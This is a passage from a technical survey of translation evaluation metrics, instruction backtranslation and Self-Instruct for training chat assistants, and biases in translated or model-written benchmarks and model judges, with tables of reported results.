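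Using several references is not a substitute. Freitag and colleagues had suggested it in their earlier work on post-editing, because several translations should cover more wordings of a sentence. But on the 2019 entries, BLEU with two standard references reached a τ of only 0.75, and adding both sets of paraphrases did not change that. BLEU counts a match with any reference, and most matches are with the standard ones.

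### Learned metrics

COMET and Google's MetricX are trained on human ratings, so they might detect improvements that BLEU misses. There is some evidence that COMET does. In Wei and colleagues' experiment with randomly drawn back-translations, COMET scores rose on the direct half while BLEU scores fell.

Neural metrics that compare output with a reference can still be affected by the reference's bias. For the 2019 WMT entries, paraphrasing the reference raised BERTScore's agreement with human rankings from 0.78 to 0.82, and raised that of YiSi-1, which also uses neural representations of words, from 0.78 to 0.84. Neither metric is trained on human ratings the way COMET is, so the effect on COMET may be different.

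Learned metrics may also undervalue fluency. Shayegh, Peter and colleagues (2025), in *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?*, ranked systems separately on adequacy and fluency, using errors that experts had marked in WMT data from 2023 and 2024. The two rankings differed on which system was better in 26 to 33% of system pairs. A metric with a single score cannot match both rankings for those pairs, and current metrics, including COMET and MetricX, generally agree more with adequacy.

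WMT's method of testing metrics encourages this. It compares a metric's ranking of systems with a ranking by the total errors that humans marked. On average, the human ranking matched the adequacy ranking on 96% of system pairs, but the fluency ranking on only 76%. One reason is that the systems entered differ more in adequacy than in fluency. Shayegh and colleagues propose adding artificial systems to the test to control how much the systems vary in each.

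A preference for adequacy can be reasonable, since a fluent mistranslation may do more harm than an awkward but correct sentence. But with this preference, a metric that does well in WMT's test could still fail to capture much of the benefit of back-translation, which is mainly in fluency. Shayegh and colleagues did not compare systems trained with and without back-translation, so the size of this effect is unknown.

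Learned metrics may also favour literal wording. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Literal Mapping*, collected 7,530 human scores for translations between Chinese and English of social media posts, culture-specific expressions, poetry and literature. They report that traditional metrics (those other than language-model judges) often give high scores to literal but wrong translations and penalise idiomatic ones. Where a metric used reference translations, these may have contributed to the problem. Except for some of the poetry, annotators chose the references from translations by Gemini 3.0 Pro and edited only 29% of their choices.

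Marmonier, Sagot and Bawden (2026), in *The Lay of the Land in Idiom-Translation Quality Estimation*, tested metrics that score a translation against the source alone, without a reference. They wrote 163 sets of sentences, each with an English idiom, a literal translation and an idiomatic one, in nine target languages. For "He will finally pay you back when pigs fly", the literal French translation has flying pigs and the idiomatic one has hens with teeth. They also joined these sentences into longer passages. The table counts the languages in which the literal versions received the better average score.

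| Metric | Parameters | Languages favouring the literal version, out of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi 2022 | 0.6 billion | 9 |
| CometKiwi 2023 XL | 3.5 billion | 8 |
| CometKiwi 2023 XXL | 10.5 billion | 4 |
| XCOMET XL | 3.5 billion | 8 |
| XCOMET XXL | 10.5 billion | 2 |
| MetricX-23 Large | 1.2 billion | 9 |
| MetricX-23 XL | 3.7 billion | 9 |
| MetricX-23 XXL | 13 billion | 8 |
| MetricX-24 Large | 1.2 billion | 7 |
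| MetricX-24 XL | 3.7 billion | 0 |
| MetricX-24 XXL | 13 billion | 0 |

Idioms are an extreme case because a literal translation of "when pigs fly" may be wrong, whereas most translationese is correct and only sounds a little foreign. Within each family, larger metrics did better, and Marmonier and colleagues suggest that these metrics have memorised more idioms. A smaller metric's mistake could therefore come more from not having learned the idiom than from a general bias towards literal style.

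Marmonier and colleagues attribute MetricX-24's improvement over MetricX-23 to more training data with expert error annotations, to the newer model's ability to work with or without a reference, or to both. Size can't explain the improvement, because the two generations have the same numbers of parameters.

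## How does self-alignment of assistants resemble back-translation?

Instruction backtranslation trains chat assistants on human-written web text paired with instructions that a model writes to fit the text. As in back-translation, the source of each training pair (the instruction) is synthetic and the target (the web text) is natural. In Self-Instruct, an earlier method, the model also writes the answers, which is closer to forward translation. Several newer versions of instruction backtranslation have a model rewrite the human text, so the assistant's answers are more likely to show traces of synthetic style.

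All these methods start from a base model, which has only learned to predict the next word of ordinary text and doesn't reliably answer questions. Developers turn it into an assistant by training it further on instructions paired with good answers. Pairs written entirely by people correspond to bitext and, like bitext, are scarce and expensive. In self-alignment, the model writes or selects most of the pairs itself.

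### Instruction backtranslation

Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, started with Meta's LLaMA base models and 3,200 seed pairs from Open Assistant, a collection of conversations that people wrote and ranked. They also took 502,133 passages from a corpus of web pages. The method has five steps:

1. Train the base model on the seed pairs in reverse, so that it predicts an instruction from an answer.
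2. Use this backward model to write an instruction for every web passage.
3. Train another copy of the base model on the seed pairs in the normal direction, and have it rate each new pair from 1 to 5.
4. Train the base model on the seed pairs and the best-rated new pairs.
5. Have the improved model rate all the new pairs again, and train the final model on the new selection.

One web passage describes the Asscher, baguette and emerald cuts of diamond. The backward model generated the instruction "List the most popular diamond cuts in the Art Deco era" for this passage. The passage then serves as the answer, although its author wrote it for another purpose.

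If x̂ is the model-written instruction and y is the human passage, training minimises −log p(y | x̂), which makes the passage more probable given the instruction. Back-translation has the same objective, with x̂ as the synthetic source sentence and y as the natural target.

Ordinary back-translation has no equivalent of the rating steps. The final selection kept 41,821 pairs, about 8% of the total. Under the rating instructions, a helpful passage that reads like a blog post gets 3 out of 5, and only text that seems to come from an AI assistant can score higher. The selected answers are still human writing, but they should resemble an assistant's answers more than typical web text does.

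The selection was inaccurate. Li and colleagues tested it on 250 pairs, a fifth of which an expert had judged good. The first rating model found only 9% of the good pairs. The improved model found 44%, and about half of the pairs it selected were good.

The main evaluation used AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 prompts. OpenAI's GPT-4 judged each answer against one from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. The win rate is the share of comparisons that the tested model wins. The 65-billion-parameter version of the new assistant, Humpback, had a win rate of 83.7%. Guanaco, a model of the same size trained on 9,000 Open Assistant examples, had a win rate of 71.8%.

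Crowd workers who compared answers side by side also preferred Humpback to several other assistants, including Guanaco and the 2023 version of Anthropic's Claude. But on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 was the judge, Claude had a higher win rate (88.4%) than any version of Humpback. The crowd workers saw a different set of prompts, which may explain part of the disagreement.

Scores on multiple-choice tests don't depend on judges' preferences. On MMLU, which tests knowledge of many subjects, the 65-billion-parameter model improved from 54.8% to 59.0%. The base model reached 63.4% when the prompt included five worked examples, so much of the improvement may come from learning what kind of answer a question requires.

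Li and colleagues also tested the parts of the method separately. Without the rating step, adding more web pairs did not improve the assistant. Selected web pairs helped, but on their own were no better than seed pairs. Combining the two worked much better than using seed pairs alone. Li and colleagues attribute this to the assistant style of the seed pairs and the variety added by the web text.

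An important difference from translation is that natural text is not automatically the right output for an assistant. Someone who wants to translate news into German can use real German news as the target, but a web page's author wasn't answering the user's question. A base model can also already write fluent web text, whereas a translation system with little bitext still has much to learn about writing the target language.

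### System prompts as data markers

Li and colleagues mark the source of each training pair with a system prompt, which is an instruction that a developer adds to the user's message. They cite tagged back-translation as a precedent. The prompt is "Answer in the style of an AI Assistant." for seed pairs and "Answer with knowledge from web search." for web pairs. The table shows how these prompts affect the win rate against text-davinci-003.

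| Markers in training | Markers at test time | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Both | 66.5% |
| Yes | Assistant only | 62.7% |
| Yes | None | 62.7% |
| No | None | 60.0% |

Removing the markers altogether lowered the win rate by 6.5 points. Each win rate has a standard error of about 3 points, so the difference could be due to chance. If the two measurements are independent, the difference is about 1.5 times its own standard error.

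Using both markers at test time gave the best result, even though no training pair contained both. In translation, by contrast, adding the tag to natural test sentences usually lowers BLEU. One possible reason is that a translation tag is an arbitrary token, while these markers are English sentences that the base model can partly interpret. They may work more like the tags that request natural or translated-sounding French. The markers also seem to affect safety, as the assistant marker tended to produce safer answers on 30 sensitive prompts.

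As with translation tags, the experiment can't show which feature of the marked data matters, because the web pairs differ from the seed pairs in both the instruction, which a model wrote, and the answer, which came from a web page.

### Self-Instruct

In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) had GPT-3, OpenAI's base model, write both the instructions and the answers. They started with 175 tasks that they and their coworkers had written. They prompted GPT-3 with eight instructions at a time, six written by people and two it had generated earlier, and it produced similar ones. It then wrote an answer to each new instruction, along with any input the task required, such as a sentence to classify. After filtering out near-duplicates and obvious failures, they had 52,445 instructions with 82,439 examples, and trained GPT-3 on them.

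One of the researchers checked a sample of 200 examples. The instruction described a valid task in 92% of them, but the answer was acceptable in only 58%. The errors in the answers are in the text that the model learns to write, unlike the errors in back-translation.

The training still helped a lot, because GPT-3 could hardly follow instructions beforehand. On 119 language-processing tasks, its score rose from 6.8 to 39.9 on ROUGE-L, which, like BLEU, measures overlap with a reference. The researchers also rated answers to 252 new instructions aimed at everyday uses. Replacing the training answers with ones from a stronger OpenAI model improved the results by another 10%.

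Self-Instruct is only partly like forward translation, because its instructions are synthetic too. Training on ShareGPT, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT, is a closer match, since people wrote the prompts and a model wrote the answers.

Self-Instruct also works backwards for classification tasks, which made up about 22% of the instructions. GPT-3 first generated a label and then wrote an input to match. Wang and colleagues used this order because GPT-3 tended to favour one label when it wrote the input first. For a task about detecting grammatical errors, for example, it usually wrote correct sentences. However, GPT-3 still generated the labels itself rather than taking them from natural text.

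*Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023) reused Self-Instruct, adding a list of topics to make the instructions more varied and more adversarial. It also describes how the assistant Alpaca combined Self-Instruct prompts with answers from text-davinci-003.

### Where traces of synthetic style should appear

The table shows how the parts of the three methods correspond.

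| | Back-translation | Instruction backtranslation | Self-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source (what the model reads) | Sentence in the source language | Instruction | Instruction and any input |
| Target (what it learns to write) | Sentence in the target language | Answer | Answer |
| Synthetic side | Source | Source | Both |
| Natural side | Target | Target, after selection by a model | Neither, apart from the seed tasks |
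| Pairs written by people | Bitext | 3,200 seed pairs | 175 seed tasks |
| Test input | News sentences, about half of them translations in most WMT sets from 2014 to 2018 | 805 AlpacaEval prompts | 119 language-processing tasks and 252 new instructions |
| Score | BLEU against a human text | Share of comparisons won, according to a model judge | ROUGE-L against a reference, and human ratings |

Li and colleagues draw part of this parallel by naming their method after back-translation and crediting Sennrich and colleagues with the idea. Wang and colleagues instead relate Self-Instruct to self-training, in which a model learns from its own labels, and to distillation, in which a model learns from another model's output. Neither paper compares Self-Instruct with forward translation or discusses whether its test scores could have the same kind of bias as BLEU scores. The predictions below are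 therefore extrapolations from the translation experiments.

Instruction backtranslation should mainly affect how an assistant responds to different kinds of prompt. Because the assistant is trained on model-written instructions, it may handle them better than the messages people type. In translation, this kind of problem was serious with beam search and small with random sampling. The assistant's answers should still read somewhat like web pages.

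Self-Instruct trains a model to write synthetic answers, so the model's own answers should have a synthetic style. Their AlpacaEval score depends on the judge's preferences, much as a BLEU score depends on the reference translation. If a model judge rates model-written prose above equally good human prose, training on synthetic answers will raise the score by more than it improves the answers, and training on human answers may look less useful than it is.

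### When a model rewrites the answers

Raw web text often makes a poor answer because it may include irrelevant material or only partly fit the instruction. In *Kun*, a Chinese version of the method, Zheng, Guo and colleagues (2024) had a chat model revise each passage to fit its instruction. Before revising, they rated only the instruction, because rating it together with the passage had discarded good passages paired with bad instructions. Human annotators judged 66% of the resulting answers excellent and 10% unacceptable.

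Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation*, measured the effect of rewriting. They prompted Meta's Llama-2-70B-chat to rewrite web text "as if written by an AI Assistant", copy as much as possible and avoid adding facts. They then trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model on 51,200 pairs of each kind. The last two columns of the table come from a later version of AlpacaEval, which compares answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, a stronger model, and adjusts for length.

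| Answers in the training data | GPT-4 as judge, against text-davinci-003 | GPT-4 Turbo as judge, against GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus as judge, against GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text, filtered | 87.4% | 16.7% | 17.7% |
| Rewritten, unfiltered | 90.5% | 17.4% | 21.5% |
| Filtered and rewritten | 91.7% | 16.7% | 19.1% |

Rewriting the filtered text added 4.3 points in the original test but nothing when GPT-4 Turbo was the judge. The length adjustment doesn't explain the change, because GPT-4 Turbo's unadjusted win rates were also nearly equal, at 11.9% and 12.1%. The stronger opponent may have made a difference harder to detect. On MMLU, the model trained on filtered and rewritten text scored 61.4%, slightly below the 62.8% scored by the model trained on filtered web text. Rewriting seems to have made the answers more appealing to some judges, but these results don't show how much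 better the answers were.

The rewritten text did move towards the model's own style. Nguyen and colleagues used MAUVE, which scores the similarity of two collections of text from 0 to 1, to compare it with answers that Llama-2-70B-chat wrote from the instructions alone. The original web text scored 0.03 against the model's answers, and the rewritten text scored 0.34. Two samples of the model's own answers scored 0.96 against each other. Rewriting also slightly reduced the variety of the text, which resembles the simplification found in translations, but the rewritten answers were still more varied than model-written ones.

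Two examples show what rewriting can add and preserve. In one, the instruction was to write a press release about Apple's purchase of the music app Shazam, and the web text was one sentence long. The rewritten version has several paragraphs, says that Apple is "thrilled", and adds quotations from both companies' chief executives. In the other, the question was when the Chicago Symphony Orchestra first toured Russia. Llama-2-70B-chat answered 1971 without the web text, but its rewritten answer kept the web page's date of 1990.

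Training on 25,600 pairs with rewritten answers gave a win rate of 90.2% in the original test, compared with 87.6% for the same number of pairs with answers the model wrote from scratch. Rewriting may have worked better because of the information in the web text.

In *Instruction-Tuning Data Synthesis from Scratch via Web Reconstruction*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a model write the answers as well as the instructions. In a third of their data, the model writes an instruction for a web document, drafts an answer and then revises the draft using the document. Both sides of the pair are therefore synthetic, and the human text is only a reference. In the other two thirds, the prompt contains the web document and a model-written request to rewrite it, and the model writes the answer. This resembles forward translation, because much of the source is natural and the target is synthetic.

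To compare this approach, called WebR, with two others, the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model on 100,000 pairs from each. Llama3-70B-Instruct generated the synthetic text for all three. In one of the other methods, Magpie, the model writes both the instructions and the answers without any web text.

| Training data | AlpacaEval 2 (model judge) | IFEval (rule-based check) |
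|---|---|---|
| Instruction backtranslation | 5.2% | 26.9% |
| Magpie | 23.6% | 33.8% |
| WebR | 25.3% | 41.4% |

IFEval uses a program to check whether answers obey explicit requirements, such as a length limit, so a judge's taste can't explain the improvement. Web pages rarely follow such requirements, so training on them gives a model little practice at doing so. The large gap on AlpacaEval is harder to interpret, because it could reflect better answers, a more familiar style or both. The result for instruction backtranslation may also understate what the method can do, because it comes from a reimplementation by Jiang and colleagues on their own web data.

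Revising the drafts with human text made only a modest difference to two benchmark scores when GPT-4o-mini generated the data. Without this step, the AlpacaEval score fell from 34.2% to 31.6%, but the IFEval score rose from 43.6% to 44.7%.

*CYCLE-INSTRUCT* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) draws the most explicit parallel with translation. It treats questions and answers as two "languages" and trains a model in each direction, without seed pairs. One model writes answers to questions found in a corpus, and the other learns to recover the questions from those answers. The second model then writes questions for answer passages, and the first learns to recover the passages. The final data combines both kinds of pair, as a translation developer might mix forward translation with back-translation.

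However, a model first rewrites each question and polishes each answer, so the "natural" sides are not entirely natural. In one experiment, the original data came from Alpaca-GPT4, whose answers GPT-4 wrote. On four benchmarks, the resulting model averaged 53.2%, compared with 50.8% for the best version of instruction backtranslation with seed pairs and 55.0% for training on all the original pairs. Shen and colleagues argue that a small seed set can pass its style and topics on to the synthetic pairs, so even human seed data may give the prompts a recognisable character.

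### Versions that keep the human answers

Training on synthetic prompts can also produce a worse assistant. Nguyen and colleagues took 12,800 instructions from each of several collections, had Llama-2-70B-chat answer them all, and trained a smaller model on each set. Instructions from ShareGPT users produced a better assistant than back-translated ones, even after the researchers removed long prompts to make the average lengths similar. The same model wrote every answer, so the style of the answers can't easily explain the result. But the ShareGPT users may have asked about more useful subjects, so the result isn't clear evidence that the synthetic style of the prompts matters.

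In some multilingual data, the prompts are actual translations. *MURI* (2024) takes a human document in one of 200 languages, translates it into English, has a model write an English instruction for it, and translates that instruction back into the original language. The original document serves as the answer. A model trained on the resulting 2.2 million pairs learns to produce human text from machine-translated prompts, which is very close to ordinary back-translation.

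In *FineInstructions*, Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026) tried to make the prompts more realistic while keeping the answers mostly human-written. They turned real queries from chat logs, forums and search engines into about 18 million templates, such as a request to compare two things, and had a model fill in the blanks from web documents. At least 80% of each answer had to be copied from the document. The method produced more than a billion prompt-answer pairs, enough to train a model from scratch.

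With equal amounts of training text, Patel and colleagues' 1.8-billion-parameter model scored 33.0% on MixEval, a collection of questions with reference answers. A model trained on an earlier set of synthetic questions and answers scored 27.1%, and one trained on the plain documents scored 24.0%. The scores show that mostly human answers can still produce competitive models. The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of realistic prompts, because Patel and colleagues also filtered their pairs with a model judge.

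Filters can reintroduce a model's preferences even when nobody rewrites the answers. *HSS-Synth* (2026), which covers the humanities and social sciences, warns that a back-translated instruction may not match its document. A model therefore answers the instruction, and the developers keep the pair only if that answer is consistent with the document. This should remove mismatched pairs, but it may also remove good human answers that differ from the model's.

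## Do translated or model-written test prompts favour models trained on similar text?

Translated tests do not seem to favour models trained on translated data. In the most direct comparison, models trained on native data did about as well or better, even on translated questions. Translating a test with a language model can make it easier for models in general, so inflated scores do not show that the test matches a particular model's training data. Tests written by a model tend to favour that model, but much of the advantage comes from the scoring or from wrong answers in the key, and only a little from the wording of the prompts.

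For an assistant, the counterpart of WMT's reversed half is a test whose prompts came from the same kind of process as the assistant's training prompts. High scores on such a test may mean that the prompts are easy or that they favour models trained on similar text.

An evaluator can separate these explanations with two models and two tests, much as Edunov and colleagues did in their double-translation experiment. If T is the score of a model trained on translated data and N is the score of a model trained on native data, then:

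matching effect = (T on translated test − T on native test) − (N on translated test − N on native test)

The result is zero if the translated test is easier for both models by the same amount, and positive if it gives the model trained on translations an extra advantage.

### Native and translated training data

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Is It Good Data for Multilingual Instruction Tuning*, trained eight base models on native or translated data in Spanish, Russian and Chinese. The models were Llama 2, two sizes of Google's Gemma and five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 1.5, ranging from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The native data came from Aya, a collection of prompts and answers that volunteers wrote in their own languages. It included nearly 4,000 pairs each for Spanish and Chinese, but only 423 for Russian.

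For the translated data, the researchers took equal numbers of Aya's English pairs and translated both the prompts and the answers, once with Google Translate and once with Command R, a language model from Cohere. The native and translated sets differ in content as well as wording because different people wrote them about different things.

The table averages the eight models' scores, in per cent.

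| Test | Origin of the questions | Native training data | Google Translate | Command R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMMLU (Chinese exams) | Native | 53.6 | 50.9 | 50.9 |
| TyDi QA (Russian questions about articles) | Native | 28.3 | 24.9 | 27.3 |
| XQuAD (finding answers in a passage) | Translated | 25.1 | 16.9 | 18.1 |
| MGSM (school mathematics) | Translated | 23.1 | 23.4 | 22.0 |
| MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | Translated | 42.2 | 41.6 | 41.5 |

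Models trained on native data scored higher on both native tests. On translated mathematics and general knowledge tests, the origin of the training data made little difference, so a developer who used only those tests could conclude that translated data was just as good. But native data had its largest lead on XQuAD, which is also translated, and the lead remained when any output containing the right answer counted as correct. These tests cover different tasks, so they can't be used to calculate the effect of matching training data to test data.

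Chen and colleagues also gave the models 50 open-ended questions in each language that native speakers had written, and 50 that people had translated from English. Two model judges, GPT-4-Turbo and Cohere's Command R+, rated every answer from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 250 points per language. These are the averages over the eight models:

| Judge | Questions | Native training data | Google Translate | Command R |
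|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | Native | 160 | 156 | 165 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | Translated | 166 | 120 | 122 |
| Command R+ | Native | 159 | 160 | 160 |
| Command R+ | Translated | 155 | 156 | 154 |

The matching effect is about −45 points with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge and about −1 with Command R+. An advantage from matching training and test data would make the effect positive. The native and translated questions had different content, but any difference in difficulty that affects all the models equally cancels out.

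The large negative figure is hard to explain. It depends heavily on the judge, since both judges scored answers from the same models, and Chen and colleagues note that nobody outside the companies knows what data these judges were trained on. The gap also varied with the training method. When the researchers trained Llama 2 on eight languages together, native data lost its lead on the translated questions. The result is therefore weak evidence that native training is especially good for translated prompts, but neither judge's scores support a matching effect.

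To separate content from wording, Chen and colleagues translated the native training data into English and back, which keeps the original content but adds the marks of translation. On CMMLU, five of the models averaged 59.4% with native data, about 58% with the round-trip version and about 56% with data translated from English, so most of the gap between native and translated data on that test came from content. On TyDi QA, the round-trip data did better than data translated from English when Google Translate made both, but worse on average when Command R did. They report round-trip results only for native tests, although translated tests would best isolate the effect of a match in wording.

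They also found that a learning rate 100 times lower nearly removed the score differences between the training sets on tests with fixed answers. They recommend it as a way to limit the harm from translated data. But such a low rate may barely change the base model, so the origin of the data would have little effect.

### Changing only the wording of the test

MMLU offers a cleaner check because the same questions have both a machine translation and a professional human translation. Chen and colleagues compared scores on the two translations for five base models, each trained separately on the three kinds of data. In Spanish, all 15 models scored slightly higher on the machine translation, by 0.3 to 1.2 points. The average gap was 0.7 points after native training and 0.8 after translated training. In Chinese, the gap was slightly larger after native training.

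These figures suggest a slightly easier test and almost no matching effect. But both versions are translations, so the comparison can't show how either would differ from questions first written in Spanish or Chinese.

On other tests, scores depend more on the translator. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (Du, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 decision models, which return a probability for each possible answer instead of writing text. Each model received the same items in English, in the benchmark's own human translation and in a new translation by a language model. The table shows average accuracy.

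| | Human translation | Model translation | English original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belebele (reading comprehension) | 94.1% | 97.7% | 98.8% |
| XNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 81.2% | 87.1% | 91.2% |

Average accuracy was higher on the model translation in all 23 combinations of benchmark and language, and 12 of the differences were statistically significant. For XNLI in Vietnamese, accuracy was 14.4 points below English on the human translation but 5.0 points below on the model translation. A developer who used only the model translation would therefore think the models handled Vietnamese much better than they did on the human translation.

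Du and colleagues suggest that model translations stay closer to the English and are easier for these models. Human translators may also have introduced errors or shifts in meaning that made the official answer less clearly right. The experiment changes only the wording, so it is good evidence that the prompts became easier. But it doesn't compare models trained on different kinds of text, so it can't show whether a match with the training data was the reason. It covers only two benchmarks and one translating model, with at most 100 items per benchmark and language.

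Smaller changes in wording may not affect rankings much. *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared a machine translation of a 500-item test of model judges with the same translation after professional translators had corrected it. The judges' relative performance was much the same on both versions. Corrected machine output probably keeps much of the machine's wording, so these two versions differ less than human and model translations do.

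Translation can also make prompts harder. On *CulturALL* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that depend on local culture, accuracy was 36.4% with the native prompts translated into English, 8.08% lower than with the originals. The paper suggests that translation lost some of the cultural context. The comparison changes the language of the prompts as well as their origin, so it doesn't isolate the effect of translated style.

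### Agreement with human judgement

A test with unnatural prompts could still be useful if it ranked models as people do. *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (2025) compared the rankings of 30 models on several benchmarks with their rankings on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers from competing models. The table gives the correlations for Chinese. A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings.

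| Test | Origin | Correlation with human votes |
|---|---|---|
| MGSM (school mathematics) | Human translation | 0.855 |
| ARC (science questions) | Machine translation | 0.818 |
| CMMLU (Chinese exams) | Native | 0.682 |
| GlobalMMLU | Human translation | 0.487 |
| MMLU | Machine translation | 0.473 |
| XNLI | Human translation | 0.233 |
| XQuAD | Human translation | 0.110 |

The paper concludes that locally written benchmarks are crucial because CMMLU had a higher correlation. But CMMLU and MMLU contain different questions, so they differ in more than the origin of their prompts. Two translated tests also had higher correlations than CMMLU, which suggests that a test's subject matters more than whether it was translated. The two translations of MMLU, which share the same content, differed in correlation by only 0.014.

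Among models of similar ability, scores on locally written tests may not match human votes any better than scores on translated tests. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge, 2026) compared three large open models, each with and without extended reasoning. Scores on a translated mathematics test correlated with human votes at −0.09, and scores on INCLUDE, a collection of exam questions from local sources, at −0.26. The mathematics scores correlated much more strongly with scores on a similar English test (0.94), as did the INCLUDE scores with scores on an English knowledge test (0.83).

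Six models are too few to tell from the two correlations with human votes which kind of test is better. The reasoning versions scored much higher on both tests but were often no more popular with users. Skorobogat and colleagues had more success with a test in which each model translated English text into another language and back. The share of good results correlated at 0.94 with the votes. That test measures a model's ability to write in another language, while exam questions mostly measure knowledge and reasoning.

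A translated test can also substitute for a native one when they cover similar material. *Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) ranked 29 models on machine-translated MMLU and on native tests in five Nordic and Baltic languages. The MMLU ranking closely matched the ranking on Swedish entrance and professional exams (Kendall's τ = 0.89), and both had the same top five models. It matched the ranking on questions about Swedish people and events less well (τ = 0.51).

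Strong models tend to do well on everything, so Thellmann and colleagues also checked whether translated MMLU could predict native scores better than a model's size and reading comprehension alone. It clearly could for four of the seven native tests, but the evidence was less stable for two and not significant for the questions about Sweden. Those questions were the only ones without multiple-choice answers, which may have weakened the result. The translated and native tests differ in content in all seven comparisons, so none can isolate the effect of translated wording.

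### Translation tests that models write

Developers can have a language model write a whole test and score the results. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) tested whether this favours that model. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts per translation direction, and all three then translated every text. The main experiment covered translation from Aymara, Bemba, Kurdish and Luo into English.

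The researchers ranked the three translations of each text from 1 to 3. A model's self-bias is its average rank on its own test minus its average rank on the other models' tests, so a negative number means that its own test favours it. They measured this in three ways:

| What the model does | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the texts only | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
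| Scores the translations only | −0.302 | −0.443 | −0.303 |
| Writes and scores | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |

In the first row, the metric MetricX scored the translations, so no model could favour its own output as a judge. In the second row, the texts were human-written source texts from Flores-200. For all three models, using the model only to score translations produced a larger bias than using it only to write the test texts.

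Xu and colleagues conclude that the two biases compound. Writing and scoring together produced more bias than writing alone, but for Gemini and GPT-4.1 they produced less than scoring alone. The rows use different texts, so their figures can't simply be added or subtracted.

Texts that are equally easy for all three models wouldn't improve the writer's rank, so the first row is evidence of some match between a model and its own writing. The size of that match is less certain, because self-bias also includes the rivals' advantages on their own texts, which lower the model's rank on those texts. The models also worked from the same lists of topics, styles and lengths but wrote different texts, so the texts differed in content and difficulty as well as origin.

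In the main experiment, the models also wrote a reference translation for each text, which may have led them to avoid anything they couldn't translate. When Gemini wrote Bemba texts without references, the average MetricX error rose from 2.73 to 8.49. The rise was much smaller for the other two models. For Bemba and Aymara, the models still favoured themselves when they wrote the source texts without references and scored the translations.

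Part of the match probably comes from poor writing in languages the models handle badly. About 22% of Gemini's texts in Aymara and Bemba broke down into repetition. In an Aymara text about mobile phones, the word *lurawinak* appears dozens of times in a row, but Gemini's English translation ends normally, with "various other activities". Gemini kept the repetition in 81% of its translations of such Bemba texts, compared with 87% for GPT-4.1 and 95% for Claude.

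Choosing the 50 most varied texts out of 200 reduced the bias from writing. For Claude, the bias was −0.205 with the least varied texts and 0.045 with the most varied. When the models wrote in English for translation into Aymara and Bemba, the bias from writing was close to zero, at 0.02, 0.05 and −0.08. These results give little reason to expect much of an advantage from model-written prompts in English.

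Xu and colleagues then had the models write and judge general chat prompts. In English, the self-bias was −0.018 for Gemini, −0.205 for GPT-4.1 and 0.005 for Claude. In Bemba, it was −0.385, −0.218 and −0.180. Gemini and Claude favoured themselves more in Bemba, which fits the translation results, but GPT-4.1 favoured itself about equally in both languages. Each model did both the writing and the judging, so the experiment can't show how much of the bias came from the prompts.

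### General benchmarks that models write

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Silencer*, separated these causes more fully for tests with fixed answers. Seven models wrote benchmarks modelled on MATH, a collection of mathematics problems, and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. To allow for differences in difficulty, the researchers divided each model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a group of comparison models:

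relative score = model's accuracy / average accuracy of the comparison models

Self-bias is a model's relative score on its own benchmark minus its relative score on the human one. The researchers measured three possible causes separately:

| Cause | What they changed in the test | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | The model paraphrased human questions, and the human answers stayed | 0.0205 | 0.0061 |
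| Subject matter | The model wrote the questions, and OpenAI's o3-mini paraphrased and answered them | 0.0247 | 0.0077 |
| Wrong answers | The model supplied the answer key for human questions | 0.0921 | 0.0545 |
| Total self-bias | The model wrote the questions and the key | 0.1032 | 0.0575 |

The causes overlap, so their separate contributions add up to more than the total. Wrong answers in the key are by far the largest cause. A model that makes a mistake when writing the key is likely to repeat it when taking the test, and the mistake is then scored as correct.

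The wording experiment comes closest to changing only the origin of the prompts. Its scores are relative, so prompts that are easier for all models should have little effect on them. The experiment is the best evidence here that models do better on prompts in their own style, although Yuan and colleagues did not examine whether this style came from the training data. The advantage is small, since a bias of 0.0205 equals about one percentage point if the comparison models average 50%.

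Rewording the questions had a similarly modest effect. When the models paraphrased one another's questions, self-bias fell from 0.1205 to 0.1074 in mathematics and from 0.0802 to 0.0759 in language understanding, but it did not fall in a third test, of common sense. Pooling benchmarks from several models reduced the bias much more, from 0.1002 to 0.0218 in mathematics, after the researchers had also adjusted the subjects and corrected the answer keys.

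## Do judges reward the style of synthetic data rather than better answers?

Judges do reward style to some extent. Most model judges choose longer answers more often than people do, and many favour their own text or text from assistants trained on their output. People like some of the same features, so part of a higher score can reflect a real improvement. Most of the experiments tested assistants that had learned from another model's answers, so applying the results to self-aligned assistants is an inference.

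### Imitating ChatGPT

In early 2023, developers trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that these models nearly matched ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) checked such claims in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* by training their own imitation models. They collected about 50,000 ShareGPT conversations, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a research collection and 10,000 examples from Discord chatbots. Their base models were GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and LLaMA (7 or 13 billion).

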